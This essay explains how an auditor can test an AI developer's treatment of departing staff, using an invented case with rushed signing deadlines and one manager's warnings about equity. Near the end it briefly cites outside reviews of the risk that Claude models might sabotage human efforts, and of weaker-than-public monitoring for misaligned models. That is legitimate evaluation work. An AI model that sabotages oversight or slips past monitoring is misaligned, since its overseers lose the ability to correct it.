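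Developers may also let an AI assistant answer leavers' questions. If Judith's reply about the "standard" agreement came from one, the auditor would need the assistant's instructions and a record of the exchange. Some companies buy AI services on terms under which the provider stores neither. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes how the December 2026 memo treats such records in criminal cases. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of human instructions and warnings and of what the AI system did. They may also ask whether choosing not to store the exchanges was reasonable given the risks.

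The Department of Justice (2026) announced the memo as guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, so it covers AI developers. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, notes that the memo imposes no duty to keep records. Smalley also quotes a warning that telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a control effective. By the same reasoning, an instruction to "be accurate about equity" would not show that the assistant's answers were accurate.

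Messages on personal phones are harder for an auditor to obtain. The Justice Department asks whether a company requires staff to copy business messages from their own phones to its systems, whether staff do so, and whether it has disciplined anyone who refused. An auditor has no right to search a manager's phone, but can ask the manager to search it and sign a statement about what was there. The auditor can also search company email for phrases such as "text me" or "let's take this offline". The departing employee has the messages too, and may be more willing than the manager to share them.

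### When the company chooses the records

A developer can comply with every request and still choose the records that make it look good. This may be unintentional, since the records are scattered among the personnel, legal, payroll and equity teams, and whoever gathers them may stop at the ones that are easiest to get.

The auditor should choose the departures from the payroll list and ask for all records of each one. It also helps to sit beside the employee who runs the search and note the search terms, dates and mailboxes. A company that won't let the auditor observe an email search might allow it for the signature log, which contains fewer secrets.

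The auditor can check whether the company supplied all its messages by comparing them with copies that leavers kept. If interviewees provide 20 messages from the company and only 14 are in the company's batch, about 30% of such messages may be missing. This estimate is crude, because people tend to keep the messages that upset them. The auditor should look at what the six missing messages have in common. If all six are more than a year old, the deletion schedule probably explains the gap, but it wouldn't explain why all six mentioned equity, if they did. The auditor should then ask for the whole batch again without naming the six.

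Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two beyond current methods. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. An offboarding audit is simpler than an audit of a model, but an auditor still cannot rule out an unrecorded phone call. The auditor can at least label each record by whether the company selected it, the auditor extracted it or a leaver provided it.

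## How does an auditor reach a finding when the evidence conflicts?

Financial auditors often find that a document and a person disagree. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, gives them a rough ranking to work with:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
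- An original document is more reliable than a copy.
- The company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them.

Auditors can also question staff, but under the standard the answers alone are not enough to show that a control works. The international standard, ISA 500, has traditionally ranked evidence similarly. It also treats notes made at a meeting as generally more reliable than a later account of it, which is useful for exit meetings.

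Most of this carries over to offboarding. The signed agreement a leaver kept is better evidence of her terms than the personnel team's template. If the head of personnel says nobody has to hurry, the auditor still has to test the claim. Asking four others in the personnel team would add little, because under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type can't make up for the poor quality of that evidence.

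Signature logs are harder to classify because an outside signing service creates them, but the company usually downloads them and hands them over. PCAOB has added a paragraph on this situation, which applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to its *Release No. 2025-004* (2025). The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company stored and processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over it work. The auditor could watch an administrator download the log, or compare a few entries with the confirmation emails that leavers received from the signing service.

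### Former staff as outside witnesses

In a financial audit, the outside source might be a bank confirming the company's balance. In an audit of offboarding, it is usually a former employee, who may have a grievance, a secrecy clause or a large shareholding in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates, which many former employees would not meet. But they are often the only outsiders who attended the exit meetings, so the auditor has to use their accounts and check them in other ways.

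AS 1105 also requires the auditor to consider how restrictions or disclaimers on a third party's evidence affect its reliability. This rule fits a departing employee bound by a secrecy clause fairly well. If she answers seven questions and declines the one about her shares, the auditor should record that she declined, not that nobody warned her.

An auditor also can't use the ranking to decide which source to consult in the first place. PCAOB staff warn, in guidance quoted in CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company's performance supported...*, that the more relevant information "may not be the most reliable, and vice versa". For example, a leaver's memory of what a manager told her the day before she signed is highly relevant but much less reliable than a signature log, which records when she signed but is irrelevant to that conversation.

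| Pressure | Interviews with former staff | Offboarding scripts | Emails and signature logs | Enforcement records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines | Partly, since people forget dates | Only deadlines in a template | Yes | No |
| Equity warnings | Yes, including spoken ones | Only if someone wrote them into the script | Written warnings only | Only if the company acted on the threat |
| Secrecy towards colleagues | Yes, if the leaver feels free to answer | Written instructions only | Some requests to keep terms private | Letters accusing someone of revealing terms |
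| Demand letters | Yes, if the recipient will talk | Rarely | Copies, if the lawyer used email | Yes, apart from threats by telephone |

A source that could not have shown pressure on departing employees is not evidence that there was none. For example, if an offboarding script doesn't mention shares but three former employees remember a spoken warning about them, the script may be genuine and the employees may still be right, because staff can say things that aren't in the script.

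### An audit with conflicting evidence

In this invented example, 40 people left an AI developer over two years. Its separation agreement gives leavers 21 days to decide whether to sign, but the signature log shows that every signing link closed after seven. The script for exit meetings is neutral and tells managers to refer questions about shares to the equity team. The head of personnel says the company always grants extensions. The auditor chooses 12 former employees at random and interviews all of them. Three (Ines and Marek, who are friends, and Dolores) recall a warning that refusing to sign could affect their shares.

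The auditor starts with the deadlines, where the head of personnel's statement about extensions might explain why the contract and the log differ. According to the log, 31 people signed within the seven days and nine did not. The auditor reads the emails of all nine and finds that six asked for more time and received a new link within a day. The other three neither asked nor signed. The statement was therefore correct for everyone who asked.

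Her statement doesn't help the 31 who signed in the first week. The covering email gave the deadline for using the link but didn't mention that the contract gave them another 14 days. Someone who read the agreement closely would have found the longer period and might have wondered which deadline applied. Others may have assumed the offer ended when the link closed.

The auditor can be nearly certain that the company gave all 40 leavers a link that lasted a third as long as the contract promised, because the log covers everybody and the auditor watched the administrator download it. The effect on their decisions is less certain, because some of the 31 would have signed within a week anyway. The signing service's settings history shows that the head of personnel approved the seven-day limit, with the comment "so we can close files faster". She apparently wanted to finish the paperwork sooner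 and gave little thought to the pressure on leavers.

The evidence about equity warnings is much weaker. Ines and Marek, who are friends, use almost the same words to describe their exit meetings with a manager called Stephen, so a cautious auditor would count their accounts as one report for now. Dolores met a different manager and doesn't know Ines or Marek.

Three out of 12 is a quarter, which suggests that about ten of the 40 received a warning. But so few interviews can't support such a precise figure, even if all three memories are accurate. If only three of the 40 had received a warning, the chance that all three would be among the 12 interviewees is:

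12/40 × 11/39 × 10/38 ≈ 0.022

At the other extreme, if 22 of the 40 had received a warning, the chance of finding three or fewer in 12 interviews is about 1.5%. Statisticians often rule out a total if a result at least that extreme would turn up less than 2.5% of the time. By that rule, the interviews leave open any total from 4 to 21, or from 2 to 17 if the friends count as one report. They are therefore compatible with a couple of careless remarks or with warnings to about half of those who left.

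The auditor can now say that at least one manager probably gave a warning, but not how common the warnings were. The best way to find out is to email the other 28 leavers one question, "What, if anything, did anyone tell you about your shares when you left?", and sort the answers by manager. More interviews with Ines and Marek wouldn't help, and neither would another look at the script.

Stephen held 14 of the 40 exit meetings, five of them with people the auditor has already interviewed. Seven of the other nine reply. Four recall a similar remark, and two of those forward messages they sent to relatives on the day of the meeting. None of the four knows Ines or Marek, so the friendship no longer matters much. Of the 19 remaining people, who met other managers, 15 reply and none recalls a warning. Dolores's manager denies giving one, but Dolores finds an email to her lawyer, sent the same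 afternoon, that quotes the remark.

Altogether, 34 of the 40 have now answered, and seven of them recall a warning. If their memories are right, between seven and 13 people received one, depending on how many of the six who didn't reply were warned. The auditor also knows that the problem lies mainly with Stephen.

Stephen says he was only reminding people about tax forms. The auditor searches the personnel team's emails for his name and finds that a leaver had complained about the remark to the head of personnel, who promised to speak to him. She says she did, but nobody followed up. Four of the six remarks date from after the complaint, so either she didn't speak to him or it made no difference.

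### Four possible findings

The auditor has now established three different things, and reporting them all as "pressure on leavers" would be unfair to the company. A short scale helps to separate them.

| Finding | What the auditor has to show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated act | Someone did it once or twice, and the search was wide enough that other cases would probably have turned up | The remark to Dolores |
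| Tolerated habit | Someone did it repeatedly, and a person who could have stopped it knew, or would have known from ordinary supervision | Stephen's remarks |
| Instructed practice | Someone with authority told staff to do it, or built it into a template or a software setting | The seven-day link |
| Not determinable | The evidence can't show whether it happened, or can't separate the other three | Whether lawyers threatened anyone |

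Repetition alone doesn't prove there was an instruction. One manager who uses Stephen's words six times probably has a habit, but if six managers had used them, the most likely explanation would be a shared instruction, even without a document. An instruction doesn't prove bad intent, as the seven-day link shows, and it is usually the easiest of the three to correct because one person can change the setting the same day.

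The grade also depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigated. After the 12 interviews, Dolores's account could have been an isolated act or the first sign of a common practice. The auditor could classify it as isolated only after 15 more people who had met other managers answered the question and none recalled a warning.

The auditor can report the finding about Stephen in two sentences: "One manager told at least six of the 14 leavers he met that refusing to sign could affect their shares. The head of personnel received a complaint about this, and the remarks continued." The first sentence relies partly on memory, so the auditor should add that two of the six had messages from the time.

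### What "no evidence found" means

The auditor also asked the company for its file of demand letters, which was empty. The company withheld its law firms' invoices as privileged, so the auditor could not check whether the file was complete. None of the 12 interviewees had received a letter, but the email to the other 28 asked only about shares. If lawyers had written to five of the 40, a random sample of 12 interviewees would have missed all five about 15% of the time.

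Reporting "no evidence of legal threats" would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean there had been none. The auditor should instead state what the company supplied, what it withheld and how many former employees answered a question about letters, and grade the matter "not determinable". The company can still improve the grade by letting an independent lawyer review the invoices.

Evaluators of AI systems have had to report similar limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic made cuts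 and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the reasoning they can't check.

An offboarding auditor should negotiate the same right before starting. Anthropic's reason for the cuts would rarely apply, since an email about a Friday deadline wouldn't help a rival train a better model. A developer could more plausibly object that the details would identify a former employee, but the auditor can usually address that by removing names and dates.

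### A few accounts and a policy

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders will mistake a few accounts for company policy. If the auditor had stopped after 12 interviews and written that a quarter of leavers recalled threats to their shares, the headline would probably have been that the company threatens its staff. Most of the fault lay with one manager, and under the company's own script he should have sent such questions elsewhere. Homewood and colleagues list reputational damage from inaccurate results among the risks of outside reviews. They also list the opposite risk, a false sense of security, which companies have less reason to complain about.

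The financial standard AS 1105 offers a partial safeguard by letting an auditor select items because they look suspicious, but not project the results onto the remaining items. An auditor who interviewed five former employees because newspapers had quoted them could report what happened to those five, but could not estimate from them how many others had the same experience.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. The auditor might send the company the factual findings and allow two weeks for a reply. The company could point out that Stephen was on leave on the date of one meeting. If it objects only that "tolerated habit" is too harsh, the auditor can print the objection beside the finding. The findings sent to the company should leave out any quotation that would let Stephen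 work out who had spoken to the auditor.

A company that worries about an auditor generalising from too few accounts can also let the auditor contact everyone who left. If it refuses to forward the auditor's email, its objection to a small sample is weaker. Even a few accounts can be representative. The first reports about OpenAI in 2024 came from a handful of people, and the documents then showed that the condition on vested equity was in the company's standard paperwork.

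### How far current assessments go

Some assessments of AI developers look only at what the companies have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

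The governance criteria include a group on risk culture, the natural place to give credit for a promise to protect staff who speak up. The score would show only that the company had made the promise, not whether Stephen was still holding exit meetings. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also found that seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could examine offboarding without the privacy problems an outsider faces.

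Published frameworks may still matter to departing employees. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer's framework included a promise about exit papers, an auditor who found staff breaking that promise might have found a violation punishable by a fine.

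METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), about the risk that two Claude models would sabotage human efforts, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. This kind of access would also suit an offboarding audit.

In a later paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the company was probably right about the overall risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities.

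METR's reviewers relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check of the text. An offboarding auditor could similarly read the personnel team's internal account of its exit process alongside the published policy. That would be worth doing, but the account would probably omit Stephen's remarks unless somebody had written down the complaint.

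Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for developers of advanced AI, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and look at the organisation as a whole. The access that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors includes governance records and staff interviews. The invented audit would fit the second level fairly well, because the auditor checked the statement about extensions against the log and the emails.

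Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The finding about the seven-day link would lapse as soon as someone reset the software to 21 days. To check whether the finding about Stephen still held, an auditor would have to question people who left later, because the company can't change a manager's behavior by changing a setting.

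None of these assessments set out to test how a developer treats people who leave. Stelling and colleagues scored policies, and METR's three reviews concerned AI systems and their effects. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's safety culture, which could include its exit meetings, but their four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social harms.

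Outside reviewers may now be getting more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access", so that evaluators could understand its systems about as well as the company does. Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in testing advanced models, which is a different skill from reading severance agreements. Ordinary employees usually can't open a former colleague's personnel file, so a reviewer with an employee's access might still need separate permission to see the payroll list and the signature log.
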